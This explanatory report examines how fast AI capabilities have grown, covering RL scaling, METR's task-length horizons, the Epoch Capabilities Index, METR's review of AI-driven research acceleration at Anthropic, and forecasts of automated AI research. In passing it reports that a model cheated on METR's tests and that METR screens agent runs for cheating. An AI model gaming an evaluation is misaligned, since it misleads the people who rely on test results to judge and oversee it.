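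RL was cheap to scale up at first because developers had spent so little on it. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He also estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation through RL alone would take another million-fold increase, which nobody could afford.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL works largely by making longer answers useful, but considers Ord's figures too uncertain to support such a strong conclusion. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its chart, which had few points. In a separate, much smaller experiment, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

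Epoch AI also expects the running costs to fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about three-fold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to ten-fold each year, although distilled models may do better on tests than in ordinary use.

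### Why the returns to reinforcement learning vary

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. In a simple case of that curve, one sixteen-fold increase in RL compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of the possible gain, and the next takes it only to 98%.

A developer can sometimes get more from RL by starting with a better model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the same experiments, reports that a larger model needed a sixth of the RL compute to match a smaller one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this relationship by training small language models on human chess games, then using RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles.

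A lower loss after pre-training predicted a higher success rate after RL. Each ten-fold increase in RL compute raised the success rate by a roughly fixed number of points over the range tested, and the gain was larger for models trained on more games. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, followed the same pattern. These results strengthen the case for pursuing small reductions in loss, because RL builds on them. They also suggest that adding up separate gains from pre-training and RL would understate the total benefit.

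In the chess experiments, as the compute budget for a model with 20 million parameters grew, the share best spent on RL rose from 5% to 32%. But extra RL barely helped the larger models when they had sixteen attempts at each puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the models choose good moves they already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves the models had almost never tried, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

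RL on one subject may also do little for performance on another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A curve fitted early in training predicted later results well for only some combinations of training problems and test subjects. A company that used sixteen times the RL compute could therefore see a large gain in mathematics and none in another kind of work.

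An average success rate can also understate the value of solving one very hard problem. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a $100,000 query might be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. OpenAI's AI agents later solved such a problem, proving in 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Genewein and colleagues list this result among tasks now possible only at steep cost. They expect costs to fall four-fold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

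In a February 2026 discussion with Tremlett, Ord expected adding compute to become about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards. He allowed that a new way of using compute might take over, as successive technologies did for Moore's law. He also warned that test scores had become a less reliable guide to other abilities, because developers apply reinforcement learning mainly to tasks that they can check automatically and care about most.

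## Task length: how long a job AI can finish

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. This measure suits the sixteen-fold forecast better than loss or chess ratings do, because hours have a true zero and no maximum. At the rates METR has reported, task length grows sixteen-fold in one to about two and a third years, far faster than the six years in the forecast.

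*How do you measure an AI boom?*, published in The Indian Express in April 2026, compared METR's chart of task lengths with Moore's law. It reported that researchers and investors were searching the chart for signs that AI progress was speeding up or tapering off.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

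1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours average out at two.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, six times each. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
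4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no single one was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The 66 shortest tasks take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

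The fitted curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be around half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

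The formula implies that, if β stayed the same, a sixteen-fold gain in the horizon would raise GPT-5's success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes from 50% to about 90%. On tasks sixteen times as long, which take a person about 36 hours, the rate would rise from about 10% to 50%.

### What the hours leave out

The difficulty of a sixteen-fold gain in task length depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. When Fithian allowed a curve instead, difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are ten-fold gains.

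The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times as fast. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of testers.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the horizons more than their growth. If every task took half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

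METR may have underestimated the growth. If the strongest testers attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and this possible bias remains untested.

Witkin also objects to the tasks themselves. A program has to be able to score them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few involve scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. METR itself listed these differences from real work. They make a longer horizon a weaker guide to what AI can do in a business, and OpenAI's internal figures suggest that real work is harder. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks in October, months after the best horizon on METR's tasks had passed sixteen hours.

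Time horizons also leave out cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a second measure, the "expenditure horizon", which METR proposed in July 2026. It is the budget with which a person and an AI agent would each achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. In METR's first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, the six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. An agent with a long time horizon can therefore still cost more than a person on a large project.

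### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the measure in a paper that METR published in March 2025. They put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

METR revised its estimates in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but the more recent trend became steeper.

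| Period METR fitted | Doubling time | Time to grow sixteen-fold | Gain in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (March 2025) | 7 months | 28 months | about 1,250-fold |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 17 months | about 110,000-fold |
| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 12 months | about 26 million-fold |

People often round the middle figure to four months, which gives a sixteen-fold gain in 16 months.

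Part of the steepening came from changing the tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. But growth had also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed a similar speed-up, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

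Fithian's flat region could explain some of the speed-up, because the best models passed through it between 2023 and early 2025. It can't explain the growth since then, which has been even faster and has involved longer tasks.

The record contains three gains of roughly sixteen-fold. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds comes from emptysqua.re and GPT-3.5's 30 seconds from Understanding AI.

| From | To | Gain | Time taken |
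|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019), 2 seconds | GPT-3.5 (March 2022), 30 seconds | 15-fold | 37 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 3.5 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 60 minutes | 17-fold | 23 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 60 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview, early version (by May 2026), at least 16 hours | at least 16-fold | under 15 months |

Each gain took less time than the one before, but the speed-up wasn't smooth. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the horizon grew seven-fold in one year.

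The last row is the least certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR had people complete only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the other 26. The gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview could be anywhere from about five-fold to a hundred-fold, based on opposite ends of their intervals.

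### After the tasks ran out

METR can measure a model's horizon only if it has some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of hard tasks. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

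Marcus pointed out that the test lacked long enough tasks only for measuring progress at a 50% success rate. There was still plenty of room to measure it at 80%, where Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours.

Cheating also makes task length hard to measure. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust task-length figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that Metavert lists as having cheated on the tests.

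Estimates for later models rely on indirect evidence and differ widely. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a broader capability score to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* mentions studies that suggest 17 weeks of work or more, which at 40 hours a week is at least 680 hours, about twenty times Todd's estimate.

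METR responded in November with longer, more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that models performed less well on work that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

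On the design task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but such grades only rank the models. They don't show whether the newer ones are twice as good or sixteen times as good, so the measure loses its main advantage on the kind of work that is hardest to score.

### Six years from GPT-3

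OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, six years before METR published its figure for Mythos Preview. GPT-3 came between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, so its 50% horizon was probably between 2 and 30 seconds. A sixteen-fold gain would have brought the best models of 2026 to eight minutes at most.

The measured horizon for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Even if GPT-3 could do 30-second tasks, that is a 1,920-fold gain, or nearly eleven doublings. At the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, the gain is still about 1,000-fold. Naam describes a similar rise at 80% success, from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

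A 2020 forecast that applied the eighteen-month rule to task length would therefore have been too low by a factor of at least sixty, which is larger than the gain it predicted.

METR's own trend was also too slow. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached about four hours by spring 2026, less than half the lowest plausible figure for Mythos Preview. In March 2025 METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take two more years at the old rate, or 14 months if the horizon doubled every four months, so on METR's tasks the prediction could come true well before 2030.

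### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Although the forecast failed here, models didn't necessarily improve a thousand-fold at each thing they do. A long task has many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing steps together than with any single step.

Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, and any failure ends the run. The chance of completing n steps is 0.99 to the power n, so half of all runs reach about 69 steps. If the failure rate falls to one-sixteenth, or 0.0625%, half of all runs reach about 1,109 steps. A small rise in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.94%, therefore lets the agent complete runs about sixteen times as long at the same success rate.

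Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who argue that the length of task a model can complete may grow exponentially even when each improvement in accuracy is smaller than the last. This could help explain why small falls in loss have come with large gains in ability.

Long horizons are still not easy to achieve. In this example, the failure rate has to halve each time the horizon doubles. Another sixteen-fold gain would require a failure rate of about 0.004%, or roughly one mistake in 25,600 steps.

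Real agents don't fit a constant failure rate very well. With a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but GPT-5's was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. A constant rate would also give GPT-5 a similar chance of success on every task of the same length. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

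The tasks GPT-5 always failed probably needed something it couldn't do at all, and a longer task is more likely to include such an obstacle. Agents can also notice and fix mistakes, which the example doesn't allow. The growth in horizons therefore probably reflects new skills and better recovery from errors as well as fewer mistakes.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that an S-shaped curve fitted METR's data at least as well as exponential growth. They used METR's estimates for the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their best-fitting S-curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025, after which growth would slow and eventually stop.

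An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. METR's estimates for the best models of mid-2025 were around 100 minutes, so the ceiling would have been near 200 minutes. In December, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, but the interval around that estimate included the ceiling. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, ruled out that ceiling, because even the bottom of its interval was five hours.

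The curve had seemed to fit well partly because Ge and colleagues measured its fit by adding up squared errors in minutes. An error of ten minutes on a recent model therefore counted for far more than predicting four seconds for GPT-2 instead of two, so a few models from 2025 largely determined the curve's shape. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a two-fold error the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that comparing the two fits in minutes was unfair.

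METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve itself because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. Here, a few new models made the 200-minute ceiling untenable. For the same reason, years of exponential growth can't rule out a ceiling at, say, a thousand hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from training it to reason. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Reasoning could sustain growth while basic ability levelled off, but growth would then end without another advance as large as reasoning training.

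This second model remained plausible for longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026. By then the best models were already well above both the forecast and the trend. METR's November results do not show the plateau the model predicted for tasks that a program can check, although the new tasks make a precise comparison difficult. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects any trend to remain hard to establish for work that needs judgment.

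Ge and colleagues had called continuing exponential growth plausible and presented their curve as an alternative, not a firm forecast. Their general warning still holds, because a steady trend doesn't guarantee the next breakthrough. But the later data also count against a constant seven-month doubling time. Using models released up to March 2025, METR had rejected faster-than-exponential curves, but horizons have grown faster since.

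### "Over 1000 times as capable"

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Like IEEE Spectrum, it treated AI's ability to finish longer software tasks as a general improvement.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue mainly, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, that an economy built around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. As evidence of how fast AI is improving, they extend the same claim over six years. Using the seven-month doubling time for METR's 80% horizons, they conclude that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable as today by the end of that period.

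Their arithmetic is correct, since a seven-month doubling time gives about a 1,250-fold gain in six years. They use the stricter success rate and a slower trend than METR's latest, and they note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

The 1,250-fold growth, however, is in the length of a task. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would become about 520 hours, or thirteen working weeks. The forecast is then that an AI system will succeed four times out of five at well-defined software projects that would take a skilled newcomer three months. An employer could understand and test that claim, but nobody can do so with "1,000 times as capable".

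The size of the gain also depends on how it is measured. In the example with a constant failure rate, an agent that cut its failures per step from 1% to 0.0008% would have a 1,250-fold longer horizon. Its errors would be 1,250 times rarer, but its accuracy per step would rise by only about 1%. All three figures describe the same improvement, and O'Neill and colleagues give no reason to equate capability with the horizon in hours.

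If the trend continues from Mythos Preview's sixteen hours, a 1,250-fold gain gives 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. With a four-month doubling time, the figure after six years would be over four million hours, or about 2,100 years of work by one person. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily divide among themselves, and no person could complete a task of that length, so there would be no human time to compare with the machine's.

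## Combined benchmark scores: is the rate of progress constant?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects, because Epoch AI calculates it from models' results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The index can show whether models are improving at a steady rate, though it can't show that one model is sixteen times as capable as another. Since 2024, models have been improving faster than before.

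### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years, according to Epoch AI, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. A harder benchmark can separate the new models, but it doesn't show how they compare with older models that nobody tested on it. Epoch AI therefore uses the results of models tested on both the old and new benchmarks to work out how much harder the new one is. By linking several benchmarks this way, it can compare models that were never tested on the same one.

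For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's score on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how steep the curve is. A model should get half the marks when C equals D. If the curve is steep, a few points on the index make a large difference to the benchmark score, and models soon get nearly full marks.

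OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, scores 142 on the index at its medium setting. It got 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest but only 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, which scores about three points lower on the index, got 8% on FrontierMath.

C and D affect the expected score only through the gap between them. Adding 1,000 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every a. The test results therefore can't determine the zero of the scale or the size of a point, so both have to be chosen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

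Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so GPT-5's score is 1.15 times as high. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, it would be 1.67 times as high. A score sixteen times GPT-5's would be 2,400 on the actual scale, which would take about 160 years to reach at 14 points a year. On the alternative scale it would be 800, which would take 54 years. Neither forecast is meaningful, because the ratios depend on which two numbers Epoch AI chose. But a gain of 20 points is twice a gain of 10 on both scales, so the index works as an interval scale if the curves have the right shape.

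As with Elo points, each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. The two FrontierMath results imply that about nine points would multiply the odds sixteen-fold, raising GPT-5 mini's score from 19% to 79%. Two models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the number of points needed differs between benchmarks. If a benchmark's curve were half as steep, the same gain in odds would take about eighteen points.

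### Converting points into task length

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index of combined benchmark scores since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, though the two rates may not be strictly comparable.

A gain of about five points on the index has roughly matched one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A sixteen-fold gain in task length is four doublings, or about 20 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A gain of that size would take about 17 months at Epoch AI's rate and 15 months at OpenAI's.

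A small change in the rule has a large effect over six years. The table shows the results at 14 points a year.

| Points for each doubling of task length | Time to grow sixteen-fold | Gain in six years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 months | about 2.1 million-fold |
| 5 | 17 months | about 114,000-fold |
| 6 | 21 months | about 16,000-fold |
| 7 | 24 months | 4,096-fold |

Claude Mythos Preview provided a test of this kind of conversion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the correlation between METR's results and Anthropic's version of the index to predict that the model would have an 80% horizon of about six hours. It turned out to be about four hours. That error corresponds to about three points on the index, or two and a half months of progress.

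METR's wide intervals add to the uncertainty. Even after METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. By the five-point rule, that gap is equivalent to about six points, or five months of progress.

The relationship could also change. A model that improved only at mathematics would gain points on the index without becoming able to finish longer software tasks. Todd thought the correlation made sense if Anthropic's index, like METR's tests, relied heavily on agents writing code. The correlation would probably be weaker for an index with a different mix of tests.

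### Signs of acceleration before METR's report

If each doubling of task length corresponds to a fixed number of points on the index, a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and curves that steepen over time, to four measures of AI capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

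An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best models' rate of improvement on the index had nearly doubled in 2024. Extending the older trend would have predicted little more than half of the points that models have gained each year since. The assumption of a constant rate had already failed once when METR began investigating Anthropic.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research and development (R&D). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and software efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys,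 and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points before and after October 2025. It used an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's and that draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Points on the two indexes aren't directly comparable, but METR needed only the ratio between two rates on the same index. An interval scale like this one supports the claim that a company is gaining points 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but not that one model is "1.9 times as capable" as another.

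METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or making about two years of progress in one. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Given all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought that the rate of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

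A change of this size would soon make the sixteen-fold forecast too low. Suppose a quantity doubles every eighteen months for three years and then grows 1.9 times as fast for another three. Its doubling time falls to about nine and a half months, and the six-year gain is 56-fold instead of sixteen-fold.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that number very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If that estimate is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

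Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made important contributions by itself. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and a company doesn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast when each employee feels 12 times as productive.

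### What METR could not publish

The full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. The removed evidence could also support more than one interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

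Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

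METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration. Readers might otherwise suspect Anthropic of exaggerating its progress, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

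METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AP reported METR's concern that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. Progress on less well-defined work may be slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and gains on the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

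### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out research compute as a cause of the acceleration. Companies use research compute to test ideas before a large training run, and they can increase it separately from training compute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar argument with a simple formula:

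software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To double software progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour, counting work by both people and AI. Doubling both labour and research compute would also be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half once that extra compute is counted.

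When labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual figures aren't public. If AI was the reason for buying the extra compute, some of the resulting growth is also indirectly due to AI.

A six-year forecast depends on this split. If AI labour is the main cause, the effect should grow as models improve. If much of the effect comes from extra compute, progress will slow when the company can no longer increase its research budget as quickly.

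Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a similar method to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests a factor of two to three, allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up came from AI.
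2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and research compute matter equally, a two- to three-fold gain from labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers may need about ten times their original output to maintain the new pace.

Cotra's result is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, but the agreement proves little. She considers her figure very uncertain, and the second step of her calculation assumes that research compute grew no faster than before. By Amdahl's reasoning, a 12-fold gain would also require AI to take over work that had filled at least 92% of researchers' time.

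### Why progress could speed up or fade out

Better AI can help researchers improve AI further, and each improvement can help with the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI does the work. A paper introduced by METR (2026) models the process in several ways. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each improvement increases research effort and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

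*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard formula from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency, A, improves. E is research effort, which that paper measures by the compute spent on experiments. A higher β means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, and a higher λ means extra effort helps more.

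Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As A grows, this rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

Forethought's analysis expresses the same condition with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. In this formula, r equals λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1.

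The table shows three examples in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes eighteen months.

| | Speeding up (r = 1.32) | Constant (r = 1) | Fading out (r = 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second doubling | 14 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| Third doubling | 12 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| Fourth doubling | 9 months | 18 months | 35 months |
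| Time to grow sixteen-fold | 53 months | 72 months | 104 months |
| Gain in six years | about 150-fold | 16-fold | about 9-fold |

All three examples look the same for the first eighteen months. When r is 1.32, each doubling takes about 80% as long as the one before, and the formula predicts an infinite gain after seven and a half years. That can't happen, so some limit would have to slow progress first. When r is 0.68, each doubling takes about 25% longer than the last, but progress never stops. New chips could also increase research effort and keep software improving at a steady rate.

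The supply of research compute may be one limit on progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks how easily a company can replace experiments with more thinking. Extra labour still helps when compute is scarce if AI researchers can learn more from each experiment. But if every new idea needs a fixed number of experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run them on.

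Human work can be a similar constraint. Jones and Tonetti model automation across the whole economy and find that growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because output depends on the tasks that people still do, which they call weak links. An AI company whose research has fewer weak links than the wider economy might avoid the problem for a while, but the last few could still slow its progress.

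Past software progress may also overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because some methods help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the error is probably small if companies measure their progress every few months, because their computing power changes little between measurements. He can't confirm that they measure it this often, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

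### What forecasters concluded

METR's report led several forecasters to expect faster progress, but Mowshowitz had already expected something similar and made only small changes to his forecast. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate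 that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so an error in that estimate could move the dates considerably.

Others reached similar dates by extending recent trends. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. These calculations assume that AI's help will keep increasing, which is the point in dispute.

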